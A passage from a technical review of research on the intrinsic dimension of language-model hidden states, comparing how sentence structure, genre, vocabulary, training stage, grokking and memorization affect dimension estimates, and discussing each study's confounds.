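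The text collections seem a plausible cause. Viswanathan and colleagues used the Pile, which includes computer code, and code tends to be repetitive and predictable. A group of documents with low ID and low surprisal could produce much of the overall correlation. Pedashenko and colleagues did find some remaining dependence among texts with very low IDs. Measuring the correlation separately for code, scientific papers and ordinary prose would show whether it holds within each.

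### Nested and ambiguous sentences

Comparisons between kinds of language are easier to interpret when the sentences differ in only one respect. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 pairs of four-clause sentences that differ only in their conjunctions. One version begins, for example, "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", and the other replaces each "and" with "that". This nests each clause after the first inside the one before it, whereas "and" leaves the clauses side by side.

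They applied TwoNN to clouds of last-token representations from 10,000 sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The estimates for the two versions were similar in the early layers. In five of the models, the estimates diverged within or just before the layers where the ID of ordinary text peaks, and the nested version's estimate was higher from then on. In Qwen, the estimates diverged much earlier. The difference was smaller with three clauses and very small or absent with two.

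A second contrast concerned centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". People find this harder to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because they have to remember the potters until they reach the verb. The harder version had higher estimates in the earlier layers, but the difference generally disappeared around the peak. In four of the six models, the easier version then had the higher estimate.

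Baroni and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from measuring the last token, because only the easier version ends inside a nested clause. They checked this with sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", where the nested clause is in the middle. These didn't have a high ID after the peak. This supports the explanation, but the sentences also end in a noun instead of a verb, so the final word could be responsible.

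The third contrast was between sentences such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", where either person could have given birth, and versions with "boy" in place of "friend". The ambiguous sentences tended to have slightly higher estimates throughout the model.

In every model and for all three contrasts, the harder version also had a higher average surprisal. In Llama, the values for the harder and easier versions were 5.65 and 5.39 for nesting, 7.98 and 7.74 for centre embedding, and 6.11 and 6.07 for ambiguity. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of complexity from those of predictability. The ID estimates do add information about depth, however, because the layers in which they differ depend on the contrast.

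Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. The prediction tended to change more often for nested sentences, and in four of the six models, removing a layer near the ID peak had an especially large effect. This is evidence that these layers matter for nesting. It doesn't show that their dimension matters, because removing a layer removes everything it computes. In the other two contrasts, the prediction did not tend to change more often for the harder version.

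### Scientific, encyclopedic and creative writing

Pedashenko and colleagues compared whole texts instead of sentences, using the persistent-homology dimension of each text's point cloud in Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and RoBERTa. They left out texts with fewer than 150 tokens because estimates for short texts varied too much.

In Gemma-2, the mean estimates were 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical sources, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion pieces, forum posts and stories. Biomedical papers had the lowest values and short fiction the highest. The order was nearly the same in the other two models. Pedashenko and colleagues infer that scientific text is simple for language models to represent, while emotion, personality and narrative need more degrees of freedom.

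Another plausible explanation is that scientific papers repeat the same technical terms, while stories use more varied wording. ID was higher in texts with more varied vocabulary. Its correlation with the share of distinct words in a moving window was 0.47 in Gemma, 0.48 in Qwen and 0.71 in RoBERTa. ID was lower in texts that repeated content words from one sentence to the next, with correlations of −0.40, −0.49 and −0.60 in the same three models. It was only weakly related to the variety of sentence structures.

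The same paper includes 189 texts, each in versions for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. The mean estimate was 9.5 for the elementary versions, which have a less varied vocabulary and repeat more words, and 12.5 for the advanced versions. This difference is as large as the one between the lowest scientific group and the highest fiction group, even though the versions of a text have largely the same content. Pedashenko and colleagues still consider genre the stronger factor.

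Repetition isn't the whole explanation. Pedashenko and colleagues scrambled the letters inside each word, leaving the first and last in place and using the same scrambling for every occurrence of a word. This preserved the pattern of repeated words but raised the estimate from 8.7 to 11.2 in Gemma and from 8.1 to 10.3 in Qwen. In RoBERTa it stayed at 9.1. Scrambled words usually break into more tokens, which changes the point cloud. Whatever the cause, a rise of more than two dimensions unrelated to emotion or narrative makes it risky to read the genre differences as differences in meaning.

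To look for causes, Pedashenko and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in which many directions correspond to a recognizable property of the text. They picked directions whose strength in a text correlated with its ID, with correlations of −0.30 to −0.43 for one group and 0.33 to 0.40 for the other. They then steered the model by adding one direction to its hidden states while it wrote:

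$$h' = h + \lambda A_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction, $A_i$ is its greatest strength in a separate set of texts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. The original text was an article about a car that wouldn't start. Adding a direction associated with low ID turned it into something like a research report, while adding one associated with high ID introduced a character called John, who had spent 30 years restoring cars.

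These examples show that the directions affect style, but a change in style need not change the ID. In the published version of the paper, Pedashenko and colleagues (2026) tested the link between style and ID more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite 40 human-written texts in the style associated with each direction, then compared the ID estimates before and after. Styles associated with high ID raised the average estimate to between about 8.9 and 9.6. Of the styles associated with low ID, some raised the average, some lowered it and the rest made no difference.

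There is therefore some evidence that personal and narrative writing raises the ID, but little that formal writing lowers it. Even the increase may come from vocabulary, since rewriting a text in a livelier style also changes its words.

### Nouns, prepositions and the number of distinct words

Other studies compare classes of words. Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, sorted the tokens of an annotated English corpus by part of speech, length and grammatical role, and measured the ID of each group in BERT and GPT-2. Open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, had higher ID than short function words, such as prepositions. Domenichelli and colleagues attribute the difference to open-class words' richer meaning and more central role in the sentence. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that across layers, the ID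 of closed-class words, which belong to small classes that rarely gain new members, rises earlier and falls sooner than that of open-class words.

But word classes also differ in how many distinct words they contain. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), using a different measure of dimension, had already found that the more distinct words a class contained, the lower its dimension at the output tended to be relative to the input.

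Osman and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary. They took passages of four Wikipedia sentences and cut each passage off right after a chosen noun in the fourth sentence. Every cloud came from 10,000 passages, but the number of distinct final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. They applied GRIDE at six scales to clouds from eight models.

The key assumption is that passages ending in the same word are closer to each other than to passages ending in a different word. Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found this tendency in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Suppose a cloud has $N$ passages and $n$ distinct final words, with each word ending $m = N/n$ passages. If the assumption holds, a passage's $m-1$ nearest neighbours all share its final word, and the next nearest ends in a different word.

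Osman and colleagues name the scale $k$ after the farther of the two neighbours, so GRIDE compares neighbours $k/2$ and $k$. This gives three cases:

- If $k < m$, both neighbours end in the same word as the passage. The estimate describes how the hidden state of a single word varies with its context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime.
- If $k/2 < m \le k$, only the nearer neighbour can end in the same word, and the estimate is a mixture.
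- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours end in other words. The estimate describes how words differ from one another, which is the global regime.

The switch begins when $k = m$. Since $m = N/n$, this happens when the number of distinct words is

$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With 10,000 passages and $k = 128$, the switch begins at about 78 distinct words and is complete at about 156.

Nouns had a higher estimated intrinsic dimension than prepositions in a sample with far more distinct nouns because the two estimates measured different things. Each noun appeared fewer than four times on average, so the estimate for nouns was in the global regime and reflected the variety among thousands of nouns. Each preposition appeared about 230 times on average, so the estimate for prepositions was mostly in the local regime and mainly reflected the effect of context on a few prepositions.

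In the comparison with 25 words from each class, both estimates were local because each word had 400 passages. The higher estimate for prepositions therefore means that, at this scale, context changes their hidden states in more independent ways than it changes those of nouns. This result can't be used to determine which class would score higher in the global regime, because a global estimate at $k = 128$ would need more than 150 distinct prepositions and the sample had only 25.

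When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against $k/m$, the curves for scales from 16 to 512 fell on nearly the same line, and the switch came where the formula predicted. The switch also came there with Levina and Bickel's estimator, in all eight models and for a mixture of word classes.

The formula only counts passages. In experiments, words cluster tightly enough for this count to determine what GRIDE measures. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all of a passage's nearest $m-1$ neighbours ended in the same word as the passage. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the clouds with the most varied vocabulary, still far above chance.

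Using more distinct words lowered the estimates in the local regime. It raised them in the global regime, until adding words made almost no difference. Osman and colleagues suggest that the local pattern arises because a word with more passages shows more of the ways context can change it. The estimator may also contribute, because each word's cluster acts as a small sample, and Denti and colleagues had found that GRIDE's estimates fall when the farther neighbour's rank approaches the sample size.

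### Which comparisons this puts in doubt

The comparison by Domenichelli and colleagues is the most likely to be affected, because open classes contain far more distinct words than closed ones. According to Osman and colleagues, Domenichelli and colleagues note this difference in diversity but do not control for it. The timing differences in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* could have a similar cause, since word clusters loosen with depth and a class with few words is more likely to be in the local regime. Repeating both analyses with equal numbers of words and passages would show how much of each difference remains.

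Comparisons between corpora are also less certain. Cheng and colleagues mostly compared each point's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours in clouds of 10,000 texts. At that scale, a final token is in the local regime only if more than 64 texts end with it. Common words such as "the" probably do, while most names do not. A natural last-token cloud therefore mixes the two regimes in proportions that depend on the corpus, which could explain part of the lower peak for novels.

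The main contrasts in Baroni and colleagues' study are more reliable because both sentences in a pair end in the same word. For nesting and centre embedding, the final words came from a list of 65 verbs, so each verb ended about 150 sentences in a cloud of 10,000. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so for both versions it was probably in the local regime, where neighbouring points come from sentences ending in the same verb. If so, the contrasts reflect how the preceding words change the hidden state of that verb.

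Shuffling a single text doesn't change how many times each word occurs, so the problem doesn't affect that result either. It could affect the genre differences, because repeated words can form clusters within the cloud from a single text. The formula doesn't apply directly to those differences, since words in ordinary text recur unequally and the persistent-homology dimension combines several scales. Repetition also makes a text easier to predict, so it may account for some of the correlation between ID and surprisal.

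Osman and colleagues found the mid-layer peak in both regimes, so it doesn't depend on whether the neighbours share a final word. Clouds close to the switch between regimes also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which they consider an artefact. As the word clusters loosen near the output, more neighbours end in other words, and the estimate moves from the local regime to the global one. The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues found in ordinary text may partly have the same cause, since those clouds probably include words close to the switch.

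## How pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting change the estimate

Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting can all change the ID estimate for the same text. A language model starts with random parameters. Pretraining on a large collection of text teaches it to predict the next token, and fine-tuning then adapts it to follow instructions or do a particular task. Users can also adapt a model without further training by putting worked examples in the prompt. Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning or examples in the prompt raise the estimate more.

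### Pretraining

The developers of Pythia published checkpoints, copies of each model saved at different points in its 143,000 training steps. Cheng and colleagues computed layer profiles for several checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, from step 512 onwards. Over training, the estimates grew at every layer and the profile became more peaked, which is consistent with untrained models having no peak.

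The size of the early growth is less certain. On Wikipedia and the Pile, Cheng and colleagues compared neighbours 4 and 8 at step 512 but neighbours 32 and 64 at step 4,000. Some of the difference between these checkpoints may therefore come from the change in scale. They used the same scale throughout only for novels.

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial sentences to control how much the text varies. Every sentence follows a 17-word template with 12 open slots, such as nationality, occupation and colour, and each slot has its own list of 50 words. In one version, a program fills all 12 slots independently. In the others, it ties neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, so that one choice settles the whole group. If "French" goes with "teacher", for example, no sentence mentions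 a French doctor. This leaves 6, 4 or 3 independent choices per sentence without changing how often each word occurs. Each version also has a shuffled twin with the words of every sentence in random order.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 sentences at a time through Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-3 and Mistral. They estimated intrinsic dimension by applying TwoNN to the last-token representations, and measured linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

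Lee and colleagues followed three Pythia models through training. The ID estimates dropped sharply shortly before step 1,000, and then the estimates for different layers spread apart. Accuracy on language and reasoning benchmarks began to rise at about the same step, and Lee and colleagues take the drop as a sign that linguistic ability is emerging. But a similar transition occurs for shuffled sentences, and in the linear dimension too, so it isn't specific to meaning. The three models also aren't independent evidence about timing, because all Pythia models see the same data in the same order.

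Early in training, the 12-choice version had a higher intrinsic dimension (ID) than the 3-choice version, whether or not the words were shuffled. From around step 1,000, this gap almost disappeared for shuffled sentences but settled at about 25 for ordered ones. The linear dimension showed no such change. By the end of training, shuffling lowered the ID but raised the linear dimension.

With a gap of 25, the ID estimate for the 12-choice version must be above 25, which is more than twice the number of choices. This is not surprising, since 50 occupations can differ from one another in several ways.

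Lee and colleagues also compressed each set of sentences with gzip, a program that finds repeated strings without analyzing their meaning. In seven of the nine models, the linear dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with the compressed size. For ID, the correlations were between −0.36 and 0.05. They conclude that linear dimension tracks the form of the text and ID tracks its meaning.

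This overstates the contrast, because ID also responds to surface variety. More independent choices increase both the compressed size and the ID, for ordered and shuffled text alike. The measures differ in how they respond to shuffling, which increases the compressed size but lowers the ID. Across the eight data sets behind each correlation, the effects of independent choices and shuffling largely cancel.

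Shuffling also increases the number of words a sentence can end in from 50, all occupations, to about 600. A larger number of distinct final words lowers the estimate in what Osman and colleagues call the local regime, which probably applies here. This could explain some of the drop in ID after shuffling. Shuffling everything except the last word would test it.

### Linear dimension from pretraining to post-training

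The choice of linear measure also matters. Across the Pythia models, the component count on the Pile grew by about 0.8 for every coordinate added to the hidden states, while the ID estimate grew by only 0.002. The participation ratio behaved differently, and for ordered sentences it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. Lee and colleagues set it aside because a flat space can't have fewer dimensions than a shape it contains. But the participation ratio doesn't measure a space that contains the whole shape, since in their data it corresponded to only 60% to 80% of the variance.

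Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used the entropy measure, under the name RankMe. They applied it to the last token's hidden state at the final layer for 15,000 web texts, at many checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. The models' average surprisal fell steadily, but the linear dimension went through three phases:

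1. It collapsed while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still ramping up. The models' outputs in this phase were repetitive and ignored the context.
2. It then expanded two- to threefold. Meanwhile, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data more closely.
3. It finally contracted as variance concentrated in the largest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in this phase.

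The phases also appeared at intermediate layers, but they only partly match the nonlinear results. The collapse probably corresponds to the drop before step 1,000, and the expansion fits the growth Cheng and colleagues found. But their ID estimates kept growing to the final checkpoint. They looked at few checkpoints, so they could have missed a small late contraction. Linear dimension can also fall without a fall in ID.

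The smaller directions can still matter after a contraction. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions stayed at about 85%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing would give.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model that learns to assign inputs to classes. The late contraction occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The small model separates the common classes first, and the dimension expands. It then has to reuse existing directions for the rare classes, and the largest direction grows fastest. This is a plausible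 mechanism for language models too, but the small model has no attention or nonlinear layers.

The initial collapse may be specific to models that start from random parameters. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained models on time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. When a model started from random parameters, its linear dimension collapsed and then expanded, as in the first two phases. When a model had already learned language, there was no initial collapse, and the linear dimension fell in the early and late layers and rose in the middle layers.

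Li and colleagues tracked linear dimension in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the three stages of the Tülu post-training recipe. The dimension rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and again during direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. It fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. After that stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower dimension goes with less varied answers, but describe their findings as mainly correlational.

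### Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt

Two studies from 2024 used nonlinear estimators to compare fine-tuning with few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples before the question. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used prompts with up to five examples and 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They applied GRIDE, with neighbours 16 and 32, to the last token's hidden state at each layer. They fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as it had been with five examples, so that a difference in ID would not simply reflect a difference in accuracy.

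In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the estimate rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak around layer 16 of 32. The peak was 14 with the question alone, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The estimates fell steeply over the next three layers. The other models showed a similar pattern, although the peak was less clear in the Llama-2 family and absent in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which was the least accurate of the models.

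Fine-tuning changed the second half of the network most. Doimo and colleagues measured what share of each question's nearest neighbours stayed the same after fine-tuning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and in Mistral, this share dropped from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Many neighbours also changed in the early layers.

The two methods also group the questions differently. With five examples, clusters in the early layers of Llama-3 matched the 57 subjects closely, scoring 0.82 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. With no examples, the score was below 0.27. After fine-tuning, the late layers instead formed a few large clusters, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter.

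The subject clusters may partly reflect shared text. The examples in the prompts come from a set with only five per subject. If each question is paired with examples from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all five-example prompts on one subject contain the same five examples. The prompts' hidden states could then be close together even if the model had learned little about the subject.

Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found the opposite order, with consistently higher estimates when the prompt contained five or ten examples than after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They applied TwoNN to the last-token representations of 5,000 prompts, for four models and eight data sets, and averaged the estimates over layers. The fine-tuned models' estimates stayed close to those of the original model without examples, but the fine-tuned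 models were the most accurate on all eight data sets. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, they scored 76%, compared with 59% for prompts with ten examples.

The average intrinsic dimension rose with the number of examples in the prompt up to about 5 or 10, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, it was highest where accuracy was at or near its best. During fine-tuning, it sometimes dropped at first but generally rose later, most in the late layers.

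Janapati and Ji note that their results conflict with those of Doimo and colleagues. Different models or tasks can't fully explain the conflict, because both groups tested the same Llama-3 model on MMLU. The length of fine-tuning could contribute, since the estimate tends to rise as training continues and Janapati and Ji stopped after four passes through the data. The scale of measurement could also contribute, since TwoNN uses much closer neighbours than GRIDE did here.

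The choice of examples seems at least as important. Janapati and Ji drew them at random for each prompt, so even very similar questions usually came with different examples. This adds variation between neighbouring points, which TwoNN would register as extra dimensions. In a further experiment, they ensured that no two prompts shared an example and found the same rise and plateau. This rules out shared examples as the cause of the plateau but does not remove the added variation. Giving every prompt the same examples would remove it.

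### What a change in the estimate can mean

A higher estimate after training or prompting could reflect new structure in the representations, but it could also come from rescaled vectors or a different mix of answers.

Uniform rescaling can't explain any of the changes, since it affects neither the ID estimates nor the entropy measure. Uneven rescaling is harder to rule out. Doimo and colleagues took their vectors after a normalization step that removes most differences in length between hidden states, but some directions could still stretch more than others. Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of text at the same checkpoint, which makes uneven rescaling a somewhat less likely explanation for their results. A stretch that affected all the texts equally probably wouldn't close the gap for shuffled sentences and leave it open for ordered ones.

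The mix of answers matters because late layers group questions by the answer the model is about to give. Most of a question's near neighbours belong to the same group, so the estimate is roughly an average over groups. If the questions a model answers with A vary in 10 directions and those it answers with B vary in 20, the estimate falls when the model starts to choose A more often, even if neither group has changed. Neither Doimo and colleagues nor Janapati and Ji held the mix fixed, and two versions of a model can be equally accurate but choose each letter a different number of times. Comparing them only on questions that both answer identically would hold the mix fixed. The mix is a less likely explanation for the higher peak that Doimo and colleagues found at layer 16, because the large answer clusters in that model are in layers 20 to 30.

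A real change in the hidden states can occur without new directions in the model's parameters. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after post-training in 29 cases. The matrices' singular values, which give the strength of each direction, hardly changed under supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Post-training mainly changed how strength was distributed across existing directions. Adding examples to a prompt doesn't change the parameters, but it also raised the peak in Llama-3.

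## Whether dimension tells generalization from memorization

A change in the ID estimate during training would be more informative if it showed whether a model was learning general patterns or only its training examples. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) defines memorization as knowledge of specific data points, such as particular combinations of tokens, and generalization as knowledge of the process that produced the data, which lets a model make reasonable predictions about unseen data.

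A model's output is often consistent with both memorization and generalization. For example, a model that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" may have stored that sequence or may have learned to count. Several groups have therefore looked for a difference between the two in the model's hidden states.

### Grokking

The cleanest evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network fits its training data almost perfectly but fails on unseen data until it has trained for much longer. Because the network memorizes long before it generalizes, researchers can estimate the dimension during each phase.

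*Less is More* describes such an experiment with addition modulo 197, which works like a clock with 197 hours. For example, 155 + 88 is 243, or one full turn plus 46, so the answer is 46. Two-layer transformers with 128 coordinates were trained on between 10% and 50% of the 38,809 possible sums, with five random seeds for each share. The paper estimates dimension by applying TwoNN to the 64 nearest neighbours of each of up to 3,000 hidden states in the last layer, all from the training sums.

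The mean local ID rose over the first few thousand steps, then fell in the runs that generalized. It stayed mostly flat in the runs trained on 10% and 15% of the sums, which didn't generalize within 60,000 steps. Every model was already answering its training sums almost perfectly before any drop, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the drop.

The drop may come from the structure of the task. Numbers on a clock lie on a circle, so a model that has found the rule can represent them with few degrees of freedom, whereas a list of unrelated facts has no such structure. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) found a prominent loop in the token vectors of models that had generalized, and reproduced the drop with three moduli. The mean local ID on sums the models had not trained on rose to between 20 and 25 during memorization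 and settled near 5 after generalization.

The dimension falls in this experiment because the correct rule is simple, which limits what the experiment can tell us about language. A model that learns more of a language's structure may need more dimensions.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had earlier trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 (*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, 2022). They varied the amount of training data and the weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. Each model's lowest last-layer ID during training averaged 8.53 among models that generalized within 40,000 steps and 16.16 among those that didn't. In some runs with little training data, the estimate stayed level for a long time, spiked as generalization began, then fell below its earlier level. Brown and colleagues suggest that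 the network was escaping from a local minimum, a solution that small changes to the parameters cannot improve.

The models that generalized often had more data or stronger weight decay, which may explain part of the gap between 8.53 and 16.16. When the estimate drops within each run is better evidence, because the amount of data and the weight decay stay fixed during a run.

### Before generalization or with it

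*Less is More* reports that the drop in dimension coincides with the rise in validation accuracy, both on average and for individual seeds, although it lists among its contributions that dimension "anticipates" grokking. Brown and colleagues also describe the two as simultaneous. These experiments therefore don't show that dimension gives early warning of generalization. They support the weaker claim that one can recognize generalization from the training data alone, which could still be useful where labelled test data are scarce.

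Linear measures of dimension give conflicting results. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tracked the participation ratio of hidden representations in networks learning modular addition. In the deepest hidden layer, the ratio halved after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while the networks took 250,000 to 500,000 steps to generalize.

This gap depends heavily on the definitions. Halving comes early in the decline, while the criterion for generalization is met late, since test accuracy had to stay above 99.9% of training accuracy for 100 steps. Kazanskii also describes a second, sharp collapse close to generalization. A signal that appears hundreds of thousands of steps too early is little help in predicting when or whether a model will generalize.

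By contrast, *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that most of the compression came after generalization. Truong measured the entropy-based linear dimension of the matrix of token vectors in small networks learning arithmetic modulo 59. The dimension kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90%. In networks without attention, the dimension at 90% accuracy was typically three to five times its final value. Truong counts compression as complete only when the dimension nears its final value, and looks for that point only after generalization, so the measured delay between generalization and compression can't be negative.

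A better comparison is how much of the total fall in dimension had already happened when the model generalized. In a small transformer it was 87%, and adding a normalization step reduced it to 25%. This part of the study used few seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the order of events evidently depends on the architecture. It also depends on which quantity is measured. Tang and colleagues found that in transformers, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the shape of the point cloud did, as measured by persistent homology. In networks without attention, the two changed at about the same time.

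Timing can't settle whether compression causes generalization, so Kazanskii intervened. An extra training penalty discouraged variance outside the $d^*$ largest principal components of each hidden layer:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} \; \sum_{j>d^*} \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of that layer's covariance matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On modular addition, this cut the time to generalization from an average of 362,000 steps to about 7,000. Targets of 16 to 64 dimensions worked well, while targets of 8 or fewer made generalization slower and less predictable. Starting the penalty too early also slowed it.

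This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty doesn't isolate dimension. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its hidden representations, which leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A control that penalized the total variance, regardless of direction, would show how much of the speed-up came from having fewer dimensions.

### Convergence and overfitting in language tasks

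Grokking is an unusual case, so *Less is More* also applies the method to two language tasks. One is dialogue state tracking, in which a model records what the user wants during a conversation, such as a cheap hotel in the north of a city. For this task, the paper trains six copies of the TripPy-R system for 20 passes through MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel and bookings.

The loss on validation dialogues was lowest after 7,500 batches, when one would normally stop training, but accuracy kept improving and the mean local ID kept falling until both levelled off at about 25,000 batches. The ID estimates behaved similarly on training, validation and test dialogues, so one could have seen from the training data alone that the model was still changing.

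A falling learning rate could produce the same result, because a network changes less as its training steps shrink. Longer runs make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In runs of 50 passes through the training data, the estimate levelled off after about 20, when the learning rate would still have been about 60% of its maximum if it fell linearly to zero.

The second task was to classify utterances in dialogues by emotion. The mean local ID of a BERT model fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 during the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 by the end of training. Validation loss also rose strongly after the first pass. *Less is More* interprets the rise in dimension as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

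The rise in dimension could reflect useful learning as well as memorization. An accuracy score that weights each emotion by its frequency began to decline after the second pass, but one that weights all emotions equally improved until about the third. In between, the model was getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones, and telling more emotions apart might itself require more dimensions.

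Validation loss got worse in both tasks, but the dimension fell in dialogue tracking and rose in emotion recognition. Using only the dimension to decide when to stop training would have worked well for dialogue tracking. For emotion recognition, whether it worked well would depend on how much rare emotions mattered.

### A familiar kind of text

Researchers can look for traces of memorization more directly with fine-tuning, because they know which texts the model trained on. *Less is More* compares a RoBERTa model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ. On MultiWOZ text, the local IDs fell by 1.19 standard deviations. If the IDs before and after fine-tuning followed bell curves of equal width, an average token after fine-tuning would have a lower ID than about 88% of tokens had before. The difference was only 0.08 standard deviations on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia.

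These figures come from validation texts, which the model had not seen during fine-tuning, and the drop was similar on the training texts. If the model's memorizing particular dialogues had caused the drop, it should have been larger on the training texts. A lower dimension therefore indicates that the model is familiar with that kind of text, not that it has memorized the example. It might help someone guess that a model had trained on booking dialogues, but it isn't evidence that the model had trained on a particular one.

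When a model specializes in one kind of text, its local IDs on other kinds can change too. Fine-tuning GPT-2-medium on Wikipedia lowered its local IDs on Wikipedia but raised them on MultiWOZ and Reddit.

### Passages that models reproduce

Another approach is to take passages a model can recite and test whether their dimensions are unusual. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) does this with four GPT-Neo models of roughly 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. The passages were each 150 tokens long and came from the Pile, on which the models had trained. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its opening, reproduced the rest word for word.

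Arnold sorted the passages by how many exact copies of each were in the training data and estimated the ID of each with TwoNN. The estimate was 2.08 for a passage from a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of boats, hippos and crocodiles around an African lake.

- With fewer than 10 copies, low-ID passages were more likely to be memorized, in models of every size.
- With 10 to 100 copies, the relationship was weaker in the large models. In the small ones it reversed slightly, so that high-ID passages were memorized more often.
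- With 100 to 1,000 copies, dimension made almost no difference.

Arnold suggests that the small models memorize complex passages because they can't compress them effectively. The reversal is slight, though, and could be due to chance, since single passages of 150 tokens give noisy estimates.

The larger limitation is that the ID estimates come from BERT, not from the GPT-Neo models that memorized the passages. BERT reads text in both directions and was trained on different data. The results therefore show that a property of the text, as BERT represents it, helps predict memorization, but not that memorized passages occupy fewer dimensions inside GPT-Neo. Using a separate model does make it easier to tell cause from effect, since memorizing a passage might itself lower the passage's dimension in GPT-Neo.

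Predictable wording could explain most of the pattern. Texts with low ID tend to repeat words and have low surprisal, and a model needs to store less of a predictable passage to reproduce it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that a model can reproduce some passages that never appeared in its training data, such as a numbered list that follows an obvious pattern. A test that checks only for word-for-word continuation would count these as memorized.

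They studied passages that Pythia models, given the first 32 tokens, could continue exactly for the next 32. Surprisal predicted memorization well for passages with few copies in the training data, but not for highly duplicated passages, because memorized and unmemorized ones had nearly the same distribution of surprisal. Arnold found the same pattern for ID, as one would expect if ID were a proxy for predictability.

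Near-copies are another possible explanation, but predictability seems more likely. Arnold counted only exact copies, so a passage listed as rare may have been common in slightly different forms, as privacy policies are across many websites. However, Prashanth and colleagues found that among rare passages without a simple template, those with many near-copies were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less. Nobody has yet tested the predictability explanation by comparing passages with equal surprisal and different IDs.

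Arnold's result is compatible with the grokking experiments, where a low dimension accompanied generalization. Those experiments track the same inputs as a model changes, while Arnold compares different passages in a fixed model. An easy passage can have a low dimension from the start, and a model can also represent a hard task in fewer dimensions once it has learned the rule.

### Low at the end, high in the middle

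Studies of model quality seem to disagree in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues found a weak tendency for better language models to have higher ID peaks in their middle layers. More accurate image classifiers have tended to have lower ID at the last layer, as have more accurate language models, though less consistently.

Brown and colleagues found both tendencies in the same networks. They trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay and dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. All the networks classified their training images perfectly, but the ones that did best on new images tended to have a higher peak ID in the early layers and a lower ID at the last layer. The ratio of the two was also related to accuracy.

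Their explanation is that the early layers need to extract many features, while the last layer needs to keep only those that matter for the answer. With very strong weight decay or dropout, the last-layer ID kept falling, but the peak fell too, and accuracy on new images got worse. A low last-layer ID can therefore mean either that a network has discarded irrelevant details or that it never extracted enough useful features, and the peak helps to tell these cases apart.

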